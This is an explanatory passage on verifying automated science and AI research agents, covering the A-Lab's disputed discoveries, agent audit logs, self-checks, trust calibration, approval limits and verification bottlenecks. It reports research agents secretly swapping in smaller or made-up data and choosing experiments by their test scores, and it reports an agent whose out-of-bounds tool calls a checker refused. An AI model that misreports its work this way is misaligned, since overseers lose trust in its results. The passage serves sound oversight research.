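This is very close to the quarter the recipe called for. The sample was almost certainly an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, a kind chemists have studied for many years. Five other compounds were lead antimony oxides whose disordered versions had been in the literature since the 1980s.

The A-Lab's misreading of the barium zirconium tin oxide was plainer. The software's fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted starting materials. They estimated that a disordered version of the target made up only 21% of the powder, although the A-Lab had reported that the target made up more than half.

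In other cases, X-rays alone could not identify the material. The predicted graph for a calcium nickel phosphate was almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate with no calcium. To find out whether any calcium had entered the crystal, the team would have needed another technique, such as measuring which elements were present.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three of its targets as predicted. Other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

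### The correction in *Nature*

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported re-analysing the X-ray data by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish those targets from other known compounds. Reviewers checked the re-analysis. The team also removed a zinc chromium iron oxide that it had mistakenly included in the training data, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

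The published counts are easy to confuse, partly because the critique and the correction both use the number 36 for different sets of compounds.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | The original claim: 34 compounds that made up more than half of the product and 7 that made up less |
| 43 of 58 | The original 41, plus two made after people reground and reheated the samples |
| 36 in the critique | The 34 main successes, plus the same two |
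| 40 of 57 | The original claim without the compound from the training data |
| 36 of 57 | The corrected claim, which also leaves out the four inconclusive compounds |

The critique's 36 therefore includes Mg₃NiO₄, which needed human help, while the correction's 36 does not. The one-line summary in the PubMed Central copy of the corrected article still gives the old figure of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

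The two sides still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version as a success if it has the same composition and basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The two sides no longer disagree much about novelty, since the corrected article acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. For many of the powders, both sides could be right about the facts: the A-Lab made a material with the intended elements in the intended ratio, and chemists had already made it.

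The two groups also disagree about the facts. Szymanski and colleagues write that, for each of the 36 compounds, they could fit the data satisfactorily only if they included the target. Leeman and colleagues had explained some of the original 43 graphs without the target. For example, they matched the graph for a potassium titanium chromium phosphate to two known compounds. Their critique came out almost two years before the correction, so it does not address the new fits.

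The corrected article shows a useful achievement, but a smaller one than the original headline claimed. The A-Lab ran for 17 days with little human help and often made its target composition, but it did not discover 41 materials.

### Why the laboratory's own checks missed the problem

The skill that exposed these errors was listing the ordinary explanations for a result and testing them as seriously as the exciting one. A solid-state chemist who sees magnesium and nickel in the same oxide will suspect that they have mixed, because their ions have the same charge and a similar size. The chemist will also know which small peak would show whether they have.

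The A-Lab's two programs were less independent than two chemists might be. A single trained neural network made all 100 identifications, so they would tend to share any mistake from its training. The second program tested how well the identified compounds fitted the data, but another compound could fit just as well.

Rietveld refinement also summarises the fit over the whole graph. A small missing peak hardly changes that summary, even if the claim to have made an ordered compound depends on that peak. Elsewhere on the graph, a peak of the same size might come from a harmless impurity. Leeman and colleagues argue that software can't judge a peak's importance from the statistics alone, because that importance depends on what the researchers want to conclude.

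People also contributed to the mistake. When the automated fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they manually switched to a disordered version of the target and still counted the result as a success. They apparently did not go on to ask whether the disordered compound was already known.

The same mistake happened again with MatterGen, Microsoft's AI model for proposing new crystal structures. Its developers made one of the proposed materials, a tantalum chromium oxide, in the laboratory. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) re-analysed the published X-ray data and identified the material as a version of a disordered compound first reported in 1971. That compound was in the reference data the developers used to check for novelty, but the two records described the structure in different orientations, and the match became obvious only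 after a 90-degree rotation.

Juelsholt also noticed that the original analysis had set the vibration of the atoms to zero, which is impossible. This error had distorted the estimate of how much of each metal was present. With a realistic value, tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms instead of the intended 33%, which is closer to the known compound's 50%. Juelsholt cautions that the 43% figure may also be wrong, because the developers did not fully describe their instrument.

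### When the record and the experiment differ

The A-Lab's critics did not dispute that its robots had mixed and heated the powders as recorded. Execution errors do happen there, and the laboratory reports an average equipment exception rate of about 3.9% over 18 months. But exceptions are only the faults that the equipment detects, and it would not detect a leaking well like those at Argonne.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a log that would make execution errors easier to trace. It would store each proposed action, safety decision, command and device response as a separate event, linked to the event that caused it. An investigator could see whether the software proposed the wrong action, a safety check blocked an action, or a device failed to carry one out. The log would also mark measurements that were missing or out of date. The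 team has built an initial control system but has not yet finished testing the design on real equipment.

Software agents can make execution errors even when no equipment fails. For example, an agent might find the full dataset too slow to work with, use a smaller one, and then write a paper that describes the full dataset. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports several such cases in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Both systems are much older than today's agents, so the error rates are out of date, but the methods for finding the errors are still useful.

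Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle that neither system could have seen in its training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether its correct label was "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels.

The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether a system had looked at the test answers. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious.

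Neither system looked at the answers, but in 7 of 40 runs, a system replaced the data with a smaller sample or made-up data. In four of these, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%, far above the limit. Two others exceeded the limit by a point or less. The seventh, by Agent Laboratory, scored 66%, below the limit of 70%, so its score gave no sign of a problem. According to the logs, Agent Laboratory had created its own data to speed up training or prototyping, which its paper didn't mention.

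### Chosen benchmarks and selective reporting

The other faults that Luo and colleagues looked for could lead to unsupported claims even if every reported number was correct. One was choosing easy benchmarks. They gave each system 20 versions of the puzzle, in random order and with meaningless names, and asked it to choose four.

Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. A system choosing at random would do that about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty. When the researchers showed it the best previous score on each benchmark, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

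The researchers also tested whether the systems reported whichever metric gave them the higher score. They created two equally valid ways to score the puzzle and added errors to the test labels that lowered one score more than the other. They found no evidence that either system favoured the higher score, but the choices were still arbitrary. When the shape-based metric came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When the colour-based metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often substituted a metric of its own.

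The systems showed the clearest bias when choosing which experiment to report. Good practice in machine learning is to choose a method by its training and validation results and to use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that followed good practice would have kept choosing the same experiment.

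After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, up from none, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. Choosing experiments by their test scores inflates results, just as the highest of many noisy leaderboard scores is likely to be too high. A reader of the finished paper would see one good test score but not how many others the system had rejected.

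### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then measured how much easier these faults are to detect with access to more than the paper. For each fault, they collected 200 examples, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create a data leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

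The reviewer, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a description of the fault to look for and either the paper alone or the paper with the code and logs of the whole project.

| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
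| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting the best test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The reviewer was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The improvement was largest for leaked data, where the evidence is in the code that splits the dataset.

Even the better reviewer raised many false alarms, which matters more when faults are uncommon. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 have a fault. At the average rates in the study, a reviewer with logs and code would flag about 78 of them and 270 sound papers. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would have a fault. A reviewer with only the paper would flag 47 faulty papers and about 400 sound ones, so a flagged paper would be hardly more likely to have a fault than one chosen at random.

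A newer model would probably do better, and so might human experts, but the study didn't test them. But the planted faults may have been easier to find than real ones, because the researchers made sure they were visible in the logs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss faults that leave no trace there. An agent that writes its own log can also leave things out, which is another reason to rely on records that agents can't edit.

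Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. The A-Lab case supports a similar rule for laboratories, since critics had to recover the data from pictures of graphs. In Chen's alignment study, a monitor compared papers with their code, which could reveal undisclosed changes to an experiment but not claims that go beyond the evidence.

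### What self-checks catch and miss

Some systems try to correct their own mistakes before a person sees the work. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a chemist's written request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses and mixes chemicals. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments. The simplest was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest was a timed reaction that used two plates of vials. They ran each version ten times and compared its instructions with correct, human-written procedures.

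AutoLabs has two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, a language model works through a list of common mistakes, such as choosing the wrong set of vials or adding several chemicals in one step. In an unguided check, it rereads the whole procedure and revises it until it finds no more errors, up to a maximum of five times.

Guided checks were better at correcting the steps of a procedure, while unguided checks were better at correcting the amounts of chemicals. Versions of AutoLabs with unguided checks had 37% less error in the amounts than the basic versions in one design, and less than half the error in all the others. Part of this improvement may have come from the model that did the checking, because the unguided checks always used a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, even when the rest of the system used a weaker one.

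Self-checks are much less useful when the system lacks the information it needs. In two of the experiments, AutoLabs repeatedly left out settings that the correct procedure included. Panapitiya and colleagues trace this to the system's instructions, which lacked details such as suitable shaking speeds and incubation temperatures. A checker that works from the same instructions cannot detect these omissions.

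The published version of the study also tested AutoLabs with people involved. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that results improved significantly when an expert systems engineer worked with the system. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the instructions were less accurate than when AutoLabs worked without human input. Adding a person therefore helps only if that person knows the work. Even the expert overlooked missing stirring speeds, caps assigned to the wrong plate, and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment.

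Researchers should also ask what a successful check tested, because robot instructions can load correctly and still contain the wrong amount of a chemical. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a news release, reports that AutoLabs successfully translated the experiments into robot instructions in every instance. According to Rock-Torcivia, the final system's instructions always loaded correctly for four of the five experiments, with occasional problems in the fifth, and the physical robot fully carried out two.

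AutoLabs runs all its self-checks before the robot starts work, so they can prevent a badly designed experiment but cannot detect a leaking vial, a misread measurement or an exaggerated conclusion.

### Which checking skills carry over

Several of these skills need little adaptation for alignment research. A reviewer can compare an agent's paper with the code the agent ran and ask how many experiments the paper leaves out. In both fields, it is also useful to examine the data that an analysis fails to explain, such as the unexplained peaks in the A-Lab's graphs. In the honesty project, these data would be the transcripts that were hardest for the scoring model to classify.

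Alignment teams can also check for impossible results. Juelsholt noticed atoms that did not vibrate, and Luo and colleagues noticed scores above a limit they had built into the test. A team whose agents were developing a detector for dishonest answers could set a similar limit by secretly flipping 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect detector would score only about 70%. A score of 90% on a large test would almost certainly mean that the detector had access to the labels or that the agents had changed the data. A score below 70% would not prove that the work was sound, as Agent Laboratory's made-up data showed.

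The ordinary explanations worth testing differ by field. An expert on crystals who reviewed the honesty project would know to look for ordinary explanations, but might not think of the likely ones. For example, the model might admit failure whatever happened, or it might have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Someone who has studied language models closely would be more likely to think of these explanations and to know what to look for in the transcripts.

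Leeman and colleagues could also search a catalogue of about 200,000 entries for known materials that matched the A-Lab's data. Alignment researchers have no comparable catalogue of the ways a model can appear honest when it isn't. A team could start one by recording each false result it finds, along with its cause and the check that exposed it. Agents could then work through the list, as AutoLabs does in its guided checks, leaving experts more time to look for explanations that aren't on it.

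## Deciding how far to trust a single result

Suppose the honesty agents report that their method raises the share of failures a model admits from 40% to 70%. A reviewer has compared their code with their paper, read the hardest transcripts and found nothing wrong. The team still has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, base the next one on its result, or use the method on a model the company plans to release.

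Even after a team has finished checking a result for errors, it could still be wrong for reasons nobody thought to check. Deciding how far to trust it takes trust calibration, which means relying on the agents as much as their reliability warrants. A team that trusts them too much will build on false results, while too little trust will lead it to repeat sound work and lose most of the benefit of automating it.

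### What a passed test is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on what share of the tested ideas are true. Suppose one in ten is true, and the test passes 90% of true ideas and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 90 true ones and 90 false ones will pass. An idea that passes therefore has only an even chance of being true, even though the test is right 90% of the time.

A second test of the 180 ideas that passed would pass 81 true ones and 9 false ones, so passing both tests raises the chance that an idea is true to 90%. This only works if the tests are independent, with no shared flaw.

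The calculation is easier with odds. A true idea is nine times as likely to pass as a false one, so each pass multiplies the odds by nine. The odds start at 1 to 9, become 1 to 1 after one pass, and 9 to 1 after two. A failure divides them by nine, so a pass followed by a failure returns the idea's probability to 10%.

| Chance before testing | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
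| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

An idea that starts with a 1% chance of being right needs three passes to reach roughly the confidence that an idea starting at 50% reaches with one. A team therefore needs a rough estimate of that starting chance before it sees the result. The best basis for the estimate is the share of the agents' earlier claims of the same kind that held up when someone checked them independently.

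### Which statements hold up

*Kosmos* is the clearest published example of such a record. The system of that name, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers behind them. A statement counted as supported if a scientist could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature. The published percentages fit only one set of whole numbers:

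| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations did much worse, but with a sample of only 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The company that built Kosmos also ran the evaluation, and its models are now old.

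One Kosmos project shows how a sound analysis can lead to a weak interpretation. Kosmos analyzed data from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled. Its estimates of how the main chemicals had changed were almost identical to those in the researchers' unpublished analysis, and it reached the same main conclusion, that the cooled brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it then ruled out that the brain was also making new ones from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this, because the measurements covered chemical levels at one moment and not how fast each process was running.

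A newer study, *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026), graded an agent's claims in more detail. The agent measures tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. In one task, it had to work out how the sheets line up in a four-layer stack of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. In some sessions the agent had the laboratory's library of protocols and rules of evidence, while in others it had only the software tools. An expert graded 151 claims without knowing which session each one came from.

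In all five sessions on this device, the expert gave high grades to the agents' decisions about what to measure. Agents without the library misread their data more often than agents with it. In each of the two sessions without the library, the agent based its verdict on four lines of evidence, and the expert judged two of the four to be wrong. One of the two verdicts still matched the expert's, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is safe to reuse. The expert helped write the library, which may have influenced the grades despite the blinding.

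On another device, HERA searched only part of the available range of settings, found no superconductivity (electrical conduction without resistance) and concluded that the device did not superconduct. The expert already knew that it did. When the operator pointed out the remaining settings, HERA searched them and found the superconducting region. Gomez and colleagues then added a suggestion to cover the whole range before drawing any negative conclusion. Alignment teams need a similar rule, because a finding of no deception applies only to the situations the agents tested, and only if the test would have detected deception there.

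Statements that someone can look up tend to be the most reliable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models explained their guesses about who had written a text, and occasionally mentioned outside facts. Another model searched the web and found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 facts it could assess. That model had also written some of the explanations, so it was partly checking its own work. The 95.9% also doesn't measure the accuracy of most of the models' more than 100,000 observations, which described the text or speculated about its writer.

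All these figures also depend on who does the grading. When a second expert regraded 145 items from the HERA study, the two grades matched 65% of the time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed AI-written criticisms of papers from Nature journals. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 87.6% of the time, but given how often they judged criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 77% of the time by chance. They agreed on how much a criticism mattered only 59.3% of the time.

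The AI judge in *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it rejected one. But when fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and experts had accepted, the judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity in 60% of cases. A rejection from an AI checker is therefore a good reason to recheck a result before deciding whether to discard it.

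A team can use rates like these as starting estimates. Passing the test from the earlier example once would raise the probability that an interpretation is correct from 58% to about 93%, and that a data analysis is correct from 85% to about 98%. If the team can run only one extra check, it will usually learn more by checking the interpretation.

### Why laboratory researchers trust robots more than models

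Researchers made a similar distinction before they had much experience with language models. For *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research*, Douglas (2025) interviewed 18 people at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between November 2022 and May 2023. The analysis covers 16 of them, leaving out one who talked mainly about commercial uses and one who did not discuss AI.

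Douglas reports that researchers hesitated to automate data analysis, but the evidence comes from two engineers who build laboratory automation. One was unwilling to automate analysis and worried about false positives and false negatives. The other questioned how biased, accurate and reproducible the algorithms were. Their concern has some merit because a faulty analysis can produce a normal-looking number, whereas a robot that drops a sample usually leaves visible evidence.

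The interviewees also differed on whether they needed explanations. One engineer thought laboratory automation could work without them, since scientists often run experiments whose results they cannot predict. Researchers who used predictive models to plan wildlife conservation disagreed. One said people wouldn't trust a recommendation they couldn't understand, so the team converted complicated outputs into rules of thumb. Another described offering managers a simpler model that might perform 10% worse.

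Douglas attributes the difference to what the experiment is testing. A laboratory robot follows a procedure written by a researcher, who can watch it or read the record. Knowing how the robot decides to move its arm wouldn't help anyone understand the chemistry. But a predictive model is itself part of what the researcher is testing. If an opaque model makes a surprising recommendation, the researcher can't tell whether the recommendation is a mistake or reflects something real.

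An AI research agent resembles the robot when it runs training code, and a reviewer can check the logs. It resembles the predictive model when it decides from a transcript whether a model lied. The agent can give reasons for its decision, but *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) warns that fluent writing makes unsupported results harder to detect. The conservation researchers' rules of thumb carry a similar risk, because an explanation can make people more willing to follow advice without improving the advice.

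Reviewers can partly address this by testing whether the agent's conclusion depends on the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues that a single run can't establish this, and proposes three changes to the data: one that leaves the correct answer as it was, one that removes the evidence for any answer, and one that makes a different answer correct. In the honesty project, the team could shuffle the order of the transcripts, and a reliable agent would keep its conclusion. If the team deleted the results for the untrained model, the agent would say that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If they swapped the labels on the trained and untrained models, it would reverse its conclusion. An agent that gave the same answer every time would probably be relying on what it expected to find. The method doesn't reveal whether the original data were sound.

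### When a success looks like a fault

Telling a surprise from a mistake is hardest when researchers are looking for something rare. *In Pursuit of the Exceptional* (Schrier, Norquist and colleagues, 2023) argues that machine learning works well when similar materials have similar properties, because each result then helps researchers find better ones. Exceptional materials often break this pattern. A small change in composition can cause a jump in performance that could not have been predicted from neighbouring results.

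After searching for tough structures, the BEAR team warned that software which automatically rejects unusual readings may discard a breakthrough.

Suppose one experiment in 1,000 is a real breakthrough, and one in 100 has a fault that produces an equally high reading. In 10,000 experiments, a laboratory will see about 110 of these high readings, of which 10 are real. Software that deletes them all will be right about 91% of the time but will delete every breakthrough. The laboratory could instead repeat those 110 experiments, adding about 1% to its work. If faults occur at random and real effects always reappear, only the 10 breakthroughs and about one faulty experiment will give high readings again.

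Running more experiments raises the chance of an exceptional result, but a laboratory won't benefit if its software then discards that result. Schrier and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in *N* independent tries as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance that each try succeeds. If *p* is one in 1,000, a laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments has a 63% chance of making at least one exceptional material.

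Some laboratories investigate outliers instead of deleting them. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), an agent looks for samples that contain an unexpected crystal or have a very different conductivity from similar materials. It then proposes a cause that researchers can test in further experiments.

Researchers can also check whether a measurement worked without considering how good the result is. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the University of Toronto, where an agent measured how well six oxidants turned a simple chemical into a dye. The team added the same amount of a reference chemical to every sample. Under the instructions for later simulated runs, a measurement with a weak reference signal was invalid, however much dye it appeared to show. The agent could retry the sample once, and if that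 failed, it had to report it as unmeasurable.

The reference signal can't reveal every fault. The team tested potassium permanganate, the best oxidant, at half, one, two and four times the basic amount, and the dye signals were 30, 78, 27 and 100 percent of the highest. The 27 looks out of place. Separate commercial software also got 27 from the same data, so the agent probably read the measurement correctly. But the team added the reference chemical after the reaction had finished, so it couldn't reveal a mistake in preparing the sample. There was also only one sample for each amount.

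The dye experiment gives strong evidence that permanganate was the best oxidant tested, because all four permanganate samples produced at least three times as much dye as any sample with another oxidant. The claim that four times the basic amount is best depends on a single sample. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) recommends naming, next to each claim, a stronger one that the evidence does not support. A report on this experiment could say that permanganate worked best in this test, but that the test did not establish the best amount to use.

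An alignment team could build its own reference signal by mixing transcripts with known labels into every batch. The team would reject any batch in which the scoring model got too many of these wrong, whether the honesty result was good or bad. It would also need to retrain the model being tested from a new random start. Rescoring the same trained model, like measuring the same chemical sample twice, checks the measurement but gives little evidence about whether the training method would work again.

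### When an agent may act alone

How much confidence a team needs depends on what it will do with the result. Suppose that acting on a false result does nine times as much harm as acting on a true one does good. Acting then breaks even at a 90% chance that the result is true, which takes two passes in the earlier example. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the break-even chance is 99%. A small follow-up experiment may be worthwhile even when the result is much less likely to be true.

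Ferreira da Silva and colleagues similarly recommend matching an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and extending it only as evidence of reliability builds up. They would also check the agent's view against measurements it doesn't control before an action with serious consequences. King notes that a false statement is undesirable, but a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment or create a safety hazard.

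The Toronto team applied this idea by setting fixed limits. Before the campaign, a researcher approved its objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the samples the agent could measure, and the number and size of injections, each of which is one measurement. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then choose and run measurements without asking each time, but separate software checked every request before it reached the instrument. The longest period without a message from a researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

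The agent correctly flagged two samples as failed transfers, where too little liquid had reached the measuring plate, and a third as a poor-quality measurement. Chemists confirmed its reading of the data and its explanation of the failures. In the weakest samples, an impurity overlapped with the dye signal, so the agent reported the amount of dye as an upper limit.

It also made requests that it shouldn't have. The software refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls:

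| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| Repeating an identical request | 3 |
| Measuring a sample already in the queue | 3 |
| Setting up a campaign that already existed | 2 |
| Using the instrument while another session had it | 2 |
| Measuring before the researcher had allowed it | 1 |
| Adding to a full queue | 1 |

Each refusal came with a reason, and the agent changed its approach. The most serious lapse came about 20 minutes after the researcher approved the campaign, when the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the record without passing through the approval step. We can't say that agents work within approved limits if someone can change those limits informally.

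Liu and colleagues then replayed the data to see how well the agent chose samples when it couldn't measure them all. With one or two injections, it never found the best of the 28 samples, though picking at random would rarely have found it either. With four, it succeeded in two of three runs, and with eight or more, in every run. It never named a sample as best without having measured it. When it had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection, compared with about its seventh under tighter limits. This happened in only one run, but it suggests that allowing more injections can change how an agent searches.

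The limits controlled what the agent was allowed to do but did not require it to stop when it was unsure of a result. The team also did not test the emergency stop or a campaign in which a warning sign pauses the work until a person responds.

HERA comes closer to deferring when in doubt. In its autonomous mode, it must stop and notify the operator if it has any concern about the safety of the device or the equipment. During one session, it noticed that a leakage current was rising faster than the voltage, although the voltage was within the approved limits. It waited 11.4 hours for the operator, who decided that the leak was acceptable. The delay was long, but the fixed limits alone would have let the agent continue.

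An alignment team could use both kinds of rule. Agents might run small training experiments without asking, but need permission to change a shared test, delete data or apply a method to a model intended for release. The agents should also stop when an unexpected result changes which of those actions makes sense.

### Relying too much on machine advice

Requiring an agent to get a person's permission before it acts is only a partial safeguard if that person accepts whatever the agent reports. People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its correct claims and reject its wrong ones. Experiments on over-reliance therefore need to include both correct and wrong claims, because someone who becomes suspicious of everything will accept fewer wrong claims without getting better at recognising them.

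Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, of which 80 are correct, roughly the rate for Kosmos. Three reviewers respond differently:

| Reviewer | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Generally suspicious | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |
| Tells them apart | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 91 |

The suspicious reviewer accepts five fewer wrong claims than the first reviewer but rejects 20 correct ones. Accepting everything works fairly well when most claims are correct, which may be one reason people slip into it. It works badly if the 20 wrong claims are the ones that matter most for safety.

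*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments on how to help people tell correct claims from wrong ones. Online participants judged a chatbot's claims about event-sequence data, which record what happened and in what order. Some saw the claim alone, some saw the code behind it, and others saw citations linking it to the steps and results of the analysis. Compared with showing the claim alone, citations raised accuracy ratings for correct claims and lowered them for wrong ones. Citations also lowered ratings of wrong claims compared with showing the code.

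This is the pattern better calibration should produce, and it suggests that giving reviewers the code isn't enough. A reviewer who sees that a claim about all users came from a step that kept only half of them can recognise the problem without reading a program. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers to general factual questions and less on wrong ones, especially when the system also highlighted inconsistencies.

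Both experiments differ from alignment research. The online participants rated individual claims and had no project that depended on the answer. An expert might use the citations better, or might skip them after months of seeing the agent get things right. Citations also help only if the cited steps contain some sign of the error. They would probably have exposed HERA's incomplete search for superconductivity, but not a badly prepared chemical sample.

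To prevent overconfidence at the writing stage, HERA's library requires agents to give each conclusion one of five confidence levels: decisive, strong, weak, consistent-with or uninformative. Its protocols specify which level certain observations support, and its style guide bars claims that rest on words such as "suggests" or "indicates". An alignment team could, for example, decide in advance that an improvement on a single honesty test counts as weak evidence, however large it is.

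Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the agent's. In HERA's main trial, the expert measured each device and sealed a conclusion before the agent began, so neither could influence the other. This was done to test the agent, but it could also keep a reviewer from being swayed by a confident report. In the honesty project, the reviewer could read 20 transcripts and write down whether the model was honest in each before looking at the agent's labels. Counting the disagreements and noting who turned out to be right would also give the team the record it needs to decide how far to trust the next result.

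## When checking takes longer than producing

A reviewer can read 20 transcripts before looking at the agent's labels when there is one result to judge, but not for each of 150 results. The study that compared agents with 28 human researchers produced about 150 scored methods for each alignment failure, in runs of up to two days. If a proper check of one method takes two hours, checking 150 takes 300 hours, so a reviewer with 30 free hours a week will need ten weeks to get through up to two days of output. If the agents start a new run every Monday, the backlog grows by 270 hours a week.

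A verification bottleneck occurs when checking results, rather than producing them, limits the pace of research. Anthropic's software flags 100,000 records each week, and the company already passes only about 50 of them to a person.

A bottleneck also limits how much a team gains from faster agents. Take a ten-month project in which people spend three months checking. If agents do the other seven months of work ten times faster, it takes 0.7 months, and the whole project takes 3.7 months. That is only 2.7 times faster than before. In general,

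speed-up = 1 ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *s*),

where *c* is the share of the project that goes on checking and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. With *c* at 0.3, agents that worked 100 times faster would raise the speed-up only to 3.3. Keeping the original agents and halving the checking time would raise it to 4.5.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they leave out any extra checking that faster agents create. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when highly capable AI does the research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes the underlying assumption that a lack of AI capability holds alignment research back. If people still have to do the checking, more capable agents will speed up only the rest of the work.

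### A proof that nobody has to read

In some fields, a machine can do most of the checking. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A part of Lean called the kernel does this checking.

On 26 October 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them and proves that none is missing. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof is about 15,000 pages long, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines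 of Lean. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read it all.

Translating the proof exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But in 34 places, Axiom had to depart from the published record in a way it considered noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list is complete. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

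The flawed proof had been in the literature for 40 years. The kernel checks an argument this long faster and more thoroughly than human readers do.

### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets the numbers be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a statement.

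People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a trivial proof of it.

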